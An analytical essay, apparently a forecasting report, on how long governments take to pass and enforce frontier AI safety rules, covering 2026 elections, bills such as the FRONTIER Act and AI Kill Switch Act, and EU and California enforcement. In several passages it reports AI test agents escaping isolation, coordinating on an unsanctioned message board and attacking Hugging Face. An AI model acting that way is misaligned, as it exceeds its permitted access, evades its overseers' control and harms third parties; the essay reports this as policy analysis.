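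Gilman concludes that the industry's leaders have accepted that governments will act only after a disaster. That is a lot to infer from one unnamed executive's opinion, reported second-hand. Someone who intends to keep building AI may also find it convenient to believe that only a catastrophe could make governments intervene.

Gilman himself describes a case in which the US government acted without one. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because tests had shown that it was alarmingly good at cyberattacks. Russell said that the White House was also starting to discuss a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them, and that such a conversation would have been unthinkable six months earlier. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks after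 the suspension, and by early July the model was generally available again. The test results were enough to make officials act within days, but the intervention left no lasting rule.

### From the July attack to the September accord

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in late August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

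This incident came much closer to a fire alarm than a laboratory test. The target was a real company, the agents had acted without permission, and their developer acknowledged it. But the damage was far less than Chernobyl's, and people could still disagree about how much a breach during a test revealed about the future.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell said that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies had signed a letter warning of enormous risk to humanity. He wanted to bar companies from releasing a system until they had shown that it had the necessary safety properties, rather than limit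 their speed.

Trump rejected these calls. Axios had reported by 14 September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Russell told NDTV that Trump considered the whole story of AI risk a hoax. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors.

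The September dispute fits the smoke experiment only in part. In Yudkowsky's account, the students kept quiet because the people around them looked calm. In September, the heads of several leading companies and many of their staff said publicly that they were worried, so fear of looking foolish was no longer a good explanation for doing nothing. Trump's reasons, according to the Associated Press, are that he sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. Someone who thinks caution would sacrifice too much will not change his mind just because others are alarmed.

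### The midterm elections

On 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) counts 27 measures against data centres that voters approved and 13 in their favour that voters rejected. Mills also reports that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at a panel that Republican and Democratic areas had voted in much the same way.

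The polls seem to contradict each other on how much AI mattered to voters:

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | The pace of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| NBC News exit poll | Importance of data centres in the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| CBS News exit poll | Importance of data centres in the vote | Major factor for over half, but not the most crucial issue |
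| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's vote | AI came last, at 1% |

Much of the contradiction probably comes from how the questions were asked. A voter can call data centres a major factor and say the same about petrol prices and corruption, but a voter asked what drove their vote has to weigh data centres against everything else. Cygnal is a Republican firm, but its result agrees with Nazzaro and Frazin, who report that the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy were voters' top concerns. Wisconsin voters also ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy in a poll included in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

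Voters are unhappy about AI even though it is a low priority for them. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good. Politicians may therefore gain from supporting strict rules, at little risk, even if few people base their vote on the issue.

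It is less clear whether voters want rules against catastrophic risk. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article in The Conversation, describes an August survey that asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and had them explain any opposition in their own words. Sixty-five percent opposed having data centres built in their community. The most common reason was harm to the environment, given by 28% of respondents, while 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry, and concern about catastrophic risk can be at most part of that. A government could satisfy many of these people by protecting water supplies and electricity prices, which would not make regulation of catastrophic risk arrive any sooner.

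The survey also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is still a correlation. People may have moved towards the Democrats because they disliked data centres, or come to dislike them because Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres.

The result has made Congress more willing to act, but it has not changed the president. Even if all Democrats voted together, they would need votes from four other senators to end a filibuster and pass an ordinary bill. Overriding a veto would take 11 other senators in total and about 31 other House members. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a law should include. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier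 AI development. Such extreme measures are now openly debated, but there is little sign that they could pass. On this evidence, the United States had probably not reached a risk awareness moment by December 2026, although a trigger for more moderate rules looked much closer than it had a year before.

### What the incidents can be shown to have caused

The July attack came before the September calls for a slower pace, the accord and the election. This doesn't mean that it caused them.

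The attack cannot have started the campaign against data centres. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, Democrats had united around the issue about a year before the election, some eight months before the attack. The reasons people gave in the August survey, a month after the attack became public, were mostly local. News of rogue agents may have added to the general distrust of AI, but these polls have no comparable measurement from before July to show whether it did.

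The attack may have helped prompt the September calls, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Amodei's essay came out about two weeks after detailed reports on the attack. But he had been warning about AI for years, and in 2025 he put the chance of its future going "really, really badly" at one in four. His essay also cited AI speeding up its own development, which METR later found at his own company. He might have written much the same essay without the attack.

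There is better evidence that the incidents influenced what lawmakers want to do. In November, a bipartisan group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that it will act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Democrats also plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and a revised version of one House bill would expand incident reporting. Concern about rogue agents would explain these plans far better than concern about noisy data centres.

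The Democratic majorities may matter more than either, and they came mostly from voters' concerns about issues other than AI. Elections happen on a fixed calendar and depend on many issues, so a government's willingness to regulate AI can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with AI risk. Forecasts based only on incidents and capabilities would miss such changes.

### Lobbying and campaign money

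The AI industry had prepared for the election long before the attack. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Its groups supported candidates from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

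That makes it doubtful that money can stop a popular backlash, but lobbyists can influence a law in other ways. Few voters will read a bill's definitions or follow a dispute about who pays for audits, and companies can weaken a law considerably while such details are being settled. Nick Penniman, whose group Issue One campaigns for political reform, told Mills's panel that some industry leaders ask for rules but hope the rules won't do much. The chip maker Nvidia sought out Democratic lobbyists in November, once it faced hearings in Congress.

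Some of the resistance comes from Congress itself. Incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI in order to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Lawmakers also haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Such disputes can cause months of delay even when most legislators want to act.

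### Competition with China

Competition with China makes governments reluctant to restrict their own developers, because each country fears the other will carry on. Companies have the same problem with each other. Russell told Gilman that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to.

But the same rivalry can produce strong rules when they target the rival. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at one of Nvidia's large customers was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lau and colleagues write that the scandal led members of Congress to push for stricter controls on chip exports. By the end of November, the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding such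 restrictions to the annual defence bill. In contrast, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, there was still no agreement on what to require of American developers.

The push for legislation moved quickly partly because legislators could revise and combine existing bills. A triggering event has more effect when someone has already drafted a law. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, but they place no safety duties on the American companies that build the most capable models.

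### How long attention lasts

Attention to a disaster has to last long enough for a government to pass a law, and past disasters vary widely in whether it did. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 was many times larger, yet Congress never passed a comparable law on the safety of offshore drilling. A disaster's severity is therefore a poor guide to whether a law will follow.

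Germany acted quickly after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011. The government shut down the country's oldest reactors for three months, and parliament voted by the end of June to phase out nuclear power. Public attention later faded, but the law stayed in force and the last reactors closed in 2023. Germany already had a decades-old anti-nuclear movement and had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the accident revived a policy that many politicians knew well. Governments imposed restrictions even faster during the Covid-19 pandemic, but most were temporary and ended within a few years.

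These are a few famous cases and not a measured rate, but they suggest that attention can fade without much harm once a law has passed. The new US Congress meets in January 2027, almost six months after the attack on Hugging Face. If it passes a law as long after the attack as an earlier Congress did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the law would come in December 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher by then.

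Further incidents could renew the attention. Oil tankers don't become more dangerous every few months, but AI developers keep releasing more capable models, so public concern may not fade between incidents. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern AI, warned in November that an AI Chernobyl is coming (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that once support for unrestricted development broke, it would "break dramatically". However, each new incident is likely to involve a more capable model than the last, so if governments wait for a worse incident before acting, they will have less time to regulate before transformative AI arrives.

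## How long it takes to make binding rules

For laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the time from formal proposal to final decision has ranged from about eight months in California to more than three years in the European Union.

| Measure | Proposed | Outcome | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | Signed 13 June 2024 | 1,149 days |
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | 235 days |
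| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 265 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 | 289 days |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2025 or later | Law by September 2026 | At most about 20 months |

The Illinois figure is an upper limit. It measures the time from the start of the state's two-year legislative session to the month when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

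The EU took longest partly because the Parliament and all the member states' governments had to negotiate a common text. California's legislative calendar forces a decision, because bills must pass by a fixed date and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto them.

Legislators often add the important parts of a bill after it is proposed. Safety rules added this way can become law much faster than the full time from proposal to enactment suggests. SB 53 had no safety duties for frontier developers when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. He added the main ones on 9 July 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill 82 days later. The European Parliament added duties for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT in June 2023, a year before the AI Act became law.

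The interval for SB 1047 is misleading in the opposite direction. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of the risks posed by their use. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. California took 600 days to get a frontier safety law, counting from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. SB 53 was also weaker, since it dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

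New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 190 days later, and only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### The two House bills of July 2026

Congress has not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. On 23 July 2026, House members introduced two bills that would give the federal government power to stop a dangerous model.

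The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone build a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

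The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Saxena reports that they split the draft up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved 11 bills from the package in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

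Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November. The main dispute is whether it should override (preempt) state laws. The June draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws on AI model development, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets.

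Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that it would leave states unable to respond as the technology changes. He said of the time limit in the earlier draft, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

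Preemption could also delay the regulation date, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write some of the federal rules. If the bill blocked state laws as soon as it passed, developers could have fewer duties during those months than before. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules were ready.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would make the federal law a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive. It would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

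The second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

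Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable reports that they meant it to address such incidents. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not apply to that attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Committee hearings slow a bill down, but somebody might notice a gap like this during them.

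Any bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, 164 days after these two bills were introduced. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it has to go through committee again.

### What a bill needs in 2027

The House should be the easiest stage. A bill needs 218 votes there if every member votes, and the Democrats will have at least 259. They will also choose the committee chairs and the speaker, who largely decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

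The outgoing Republican leadership was less eager. In September, 107 Democrats asked the speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, Saxena writes. Johnson had said a few days earlier that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

Several committees will still have jurisdiction over any broad AI law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees and the Kill Switch Act to a third. A fourth received the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. If the department was slow, the pause would last longer, whereas under the other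 bills developers could continue while officials wrote the rules. A bill with such a pause would be much harder to pass than the others.

Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, but it is easier to vote to let states keep regulating AI than to impose new duties on AI companies.

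Some budget bills need only a simple majority, but Senate rules limit them to measures that affect spending or revenue, which would exclude most safety requirements. The Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule if nearly all of them agreed. Even then, the president could veto the bill.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. Trump ruled out mandatory licences for new models in Executive Order 14409. He might still sign a law that overrides state rules, since the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trahan's rewrite would make the bill more attractive to Democrats but remove much of what the White House wanted.

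Sponsors could instead attach safety rules to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year and presidents rarely want to block. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, the only override of his first term. Lawmakers concentrated on chip exports for the bill due at the end of 2026. If that bill leaves out safety duties for developers, the next opportunity to pass them in a defence bill will probably not come until late 2027.

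### Why the measured intervals mislead

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. It reports that several measures took over a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. Readers could easily take these times as an estimate of how long Congress would need to regulate frontier AI.

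But Hung and colleagues were studying which risks and parts of the economy the documents covered, and mentioned the delays only in passing. None of their three examples deals with catastrophic risk. The 664-day measure set up a research fellowship on water at the National Weather Service, the 445-day measure created AI training for federal purchasing staff, and the 435-day measure was part of a law against human trafficking. The 684 documents also include proposals that never became law, so only some of them can be used to measure how long legislation takes.

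A bill introduced at the start of January 2027 would pass in late September if it took as long as SB 53, and in late October 2028 if it took as long as the weather fellowship. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so on that forecast the bill could pass first at SB 53's pace but not at the fellowship's. Both dates assume that the bill passes, and most bills don't.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that lobbies against many state AI laws, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) were enacted. Averaging the time to enactment over only enacted bills creates selection bias, because it leaves out most bills, including those that met the strongest opposition.

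Such an average would leave out Utah's HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable". It then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the next session.

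Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, can keep unfinished bills in the data. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so the researchers know only that they lived at least that long. Similarly, a bill still pending after 132 days will take at least 132 days.

The usual calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, divides time into periods:

P(enacted by the end of period *k*) = 1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁)(1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) … (1 − *d*ₖ/*n*ₖ)

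Here *n* is the number of bills still pending and under observation at the start of a period, and *d* is the number enacted during it. The fraction *d*/*n* is the chance that a bill passes in that period if it has not passed already.

Suppose a legislature received 50 bills two years ago and another 50 one year ago. Five bills from each group passed in their first year, and nine from the older group passed in their second. Only 10 of the 100 bills passed within a year, but they make up more than half of the 19 laws, so looking only at laws would make it seem that bills usually pass quickly. Of the 45 older bills that remained after the first year, nine, or 20%, passed in their second. The estimated chance of passing within two years is therefore 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Dividing 19 laws by 100 bills would give 19%, which is too low because the newer bills have not had a second year.

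A vetoed or expired bill can no longer pass. If a researcher records it as unfinished, the calculation will give it the same chance of passing as bills still under consideration. Researchers usually avoid this by counting failure as a second possible outcome, which statisticians call a competing risk.

For *R*, following a government makes more sense than following a single bill. SB 1047 failed, but California passed a frontier safety law the following year. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a federal AI safety bill in November 2023. It expired in January 2025, and WLRN reports that in September 2026 they were working on a new version. Three years after the first version, Congress still had not passed a comparable law.

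Those three years are weak evidence about the future. Suppose the hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that a law passes if none has passed already, is constant. At a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of seeing no law for three years is about 55%, and the chance of getting one in the next year is 18%. At a rate of 1 a year, those chances are about 5% and 63%. The federal record alone can't rule out either rate, and the rate probably changed when voters replaced the majority in both chambers.

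A complete record of bills would still leave out the work done before they were introduced. Senators introduced a bill to speed up energy and construction permits in September 2026, and it reached the House floor on 1 December. Brett Guthrie said in his floor speech that his committee had already held 18 hearings and heard 81 expert witnesses on permitting (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). An AI safety law might also move quickly in 2027 because its drafters spent 2026 arguing over the text.

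### Laws passed soon after a crisis

Legislatures can act within weeks when a crisis is severe enough.

| Law | Crisis | Proposed | Enacted | From crisis to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 23 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 days |
| US bank rescue | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
| New Zealand gun ban | Christchurch shootings, 15 March 2019 | 1 April 2019 | 11 April 2019 | 27 days |

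The PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance powers, passed three days after its final text was introduced. Legislators had spent weeks negotiating earlier versions, and the Justice Department had wanted many of the powers for years. Congress made some of the powers temporary, which reassured members who had little time to study the bill.

The Treasury had a plan for buying banks' bad assets months before Lehman Brothers failed. The House rejected the first version of the rescue on 29 September 2008, and share prices fell sharply. It approved a revised version four days later.

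New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, and the government and the main opposition party both supported the ban on most semi-automatic weapons. Six days after the shootings, while officials were still writing the bill, the government used an existing power to restrict sales of these weapons.

In each case the executive wanted the law, and officials could build on earlier plans or existing powers. American legislators have draft AI laws ready, but the president doesn't want strong ones. A disaster could shorten the legislative lag from a year or more to a few weeks if it changed Trump's mind, but otherwise it might hardly shorten it.

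These laws were also chosen because they passed quickly, so their average is a poor guide to how long laws usually take after a disaster. The 2008 crisis also led to a much slower law, the Dodd–Frank Act, which rewrote the rules for American banks and became law on 21 July 2010, 674 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. Congress could release money quickly, but it took much longer to agree on how banks should behave in future. A law that lets an official shut down a model in an emergency might pass as quickly as the bank rescue, but detailed duties to test models and control how companies use them are more like Dodd–Frank.

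### Acting without a new law

The executive can act without waiting for new legislation if existing law already gives it the power it needs. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Because he did this by executive order, Trump was later able to revoke the requirement without a vote in Congress.

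Trump has used executive orders to encourage voluntary checks and to resist state regulation. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that, shortly before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In an earlier order, signed in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous.

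Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But a presidential order can put pressure on a state before any court rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act. The state replaced the act with a weaker law in May 2026, before a court had ruled on either suit. Colorado's act was mainly about discrimination, but similar pressure could also lead a state to weaken rules on catastrophic risk.

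The Commerce Department used a stronger power in June 2026, when it restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls. Congress had passed the main export-control law in 2018, so the department did not have to wait for new legislation. But Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive technology away from foreign buyers. It lets officials restrict who can use a model, but it is a poor basis for requiring safety tests or controlling what a developer does with a model internally. Officials can also lift the restrictions whenever they choose, and they lifted these within weeks.

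The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvisation with an emergency power designed for AI. An order could last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and officials could renew a 90-day order only with new evidence. The act would give federal officials clearer authority, but they could no longer use other laws to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

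The quickest agreement of 2026 was the voluntary White House accord, which came 17 days after Amodei called for slower AI progress. It is not effective regulation, because it imposes no legal duty to carry out the promised controls and audits and no penalty on a company that ignores them. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a consumer-protection claim for misleading people, but that would not make the model safer. Legislators could still make the accord's audits mandatory, which might be easier once the companies have accepted them in principle, or they could decide that the accord has made a law less urgent.

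## How long it takes a law to have effect

After a governor or president signs an AI law, developers can usually carry on as before for months. Officials have to write the detailed rules, hire people who understand the technology and obtain companies' records before they can inspect or fine anyone. The time this takes is part of the implementation lag, *I*.

| Law | Signed | Duties on frontier developers | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
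|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | From 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Information requests, no fine |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | No publicly known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | From 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | By September 2026 | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Not yet in force |

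California was the quickest, with duties that began 94 days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. New York gave developers 378 days. The state spent part of that time settling the final text, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

In the EU, the duties on general-purpose AI models began 415 days after the AI Act was signed, but nobody could fine a company for ignoring them until the European Commission gained that power a year later, on 2 August 2026 (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

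A federal law that moved at SB 53's pace would pass in late September 2027. On California's schedule, its duties would then apply by the end of that year. On the EU's schedule, officials could not enforce them until November 2029.

Legislators can also move a start date after setting it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards on how companies could comply. These duties have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the EU kept its dates for general-purpose models. But any safety law that leaves its technical details for later could be delayed in the same way.

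### Writing the details and staffing the regulator

The EU avoided that problem for general-purpose models by having independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice, which it published 23 days before the duties began. A company can follow the code to show that it meets the law. Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. They must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattack.

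California's duties took effect before the state was fully ready to administer them. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. When Mondaq published its compliance guide for companies, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was providing contact details in the meantime.

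Part of the delay depends on how specific the law is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular testing protocol. Principles go out of date more slowly than specific rules but are harder to enforce, because someone has to work out what they require in each case. A short law full of principles may therefore shorten *L* but lengthen *I*.

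Schuett and colleagues still recommend starting with principles, since the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. They also recommend closely overseeing how developers comply and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Without that expertise, developers would largely decide for themselves whether they were complying.

New York has used the months before its RAISE Act takes effect to prepare for it. The act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November the state opened the portal through which large developers must register by 1 January. It also launched a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). On 17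 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). These steps should shorten the wait between the start date and the first inspection. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Regulators also need information about what happens inside a company. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and New York will collect similar summaries. These reports are confidential, and other states do not automatically see them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share them over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

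### The enforcement record

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered model safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which is mainly a copyright matter.

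Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and a company that gives a false or misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information.

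The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. It exempts some research, and some lawyers think it covers only models that are already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read it more broadly, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

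The Commission's record under other technology laws gives a rough idea of how long a case might take. It opened investigations of Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined both 13 months later. It fined X under the Digital Services Act almost two years after opening that case. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2027 and finds a breach, a fine would come between February and December 2028 at the same pace.

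The Commission can demand changes without first imposing a fine, because it can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has not yet used this power.

The toughest action so far came from California and seems to rest mainly on older law. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can draw on breaches of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

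California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI about four months after the attack, much sooner than the EU is likely to reach a decision. He had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, but getting information was still hard. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his complaint that OpenAI answered with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

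There is less evidence about SB 53 itself. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No penalty for this had been made public by early December.

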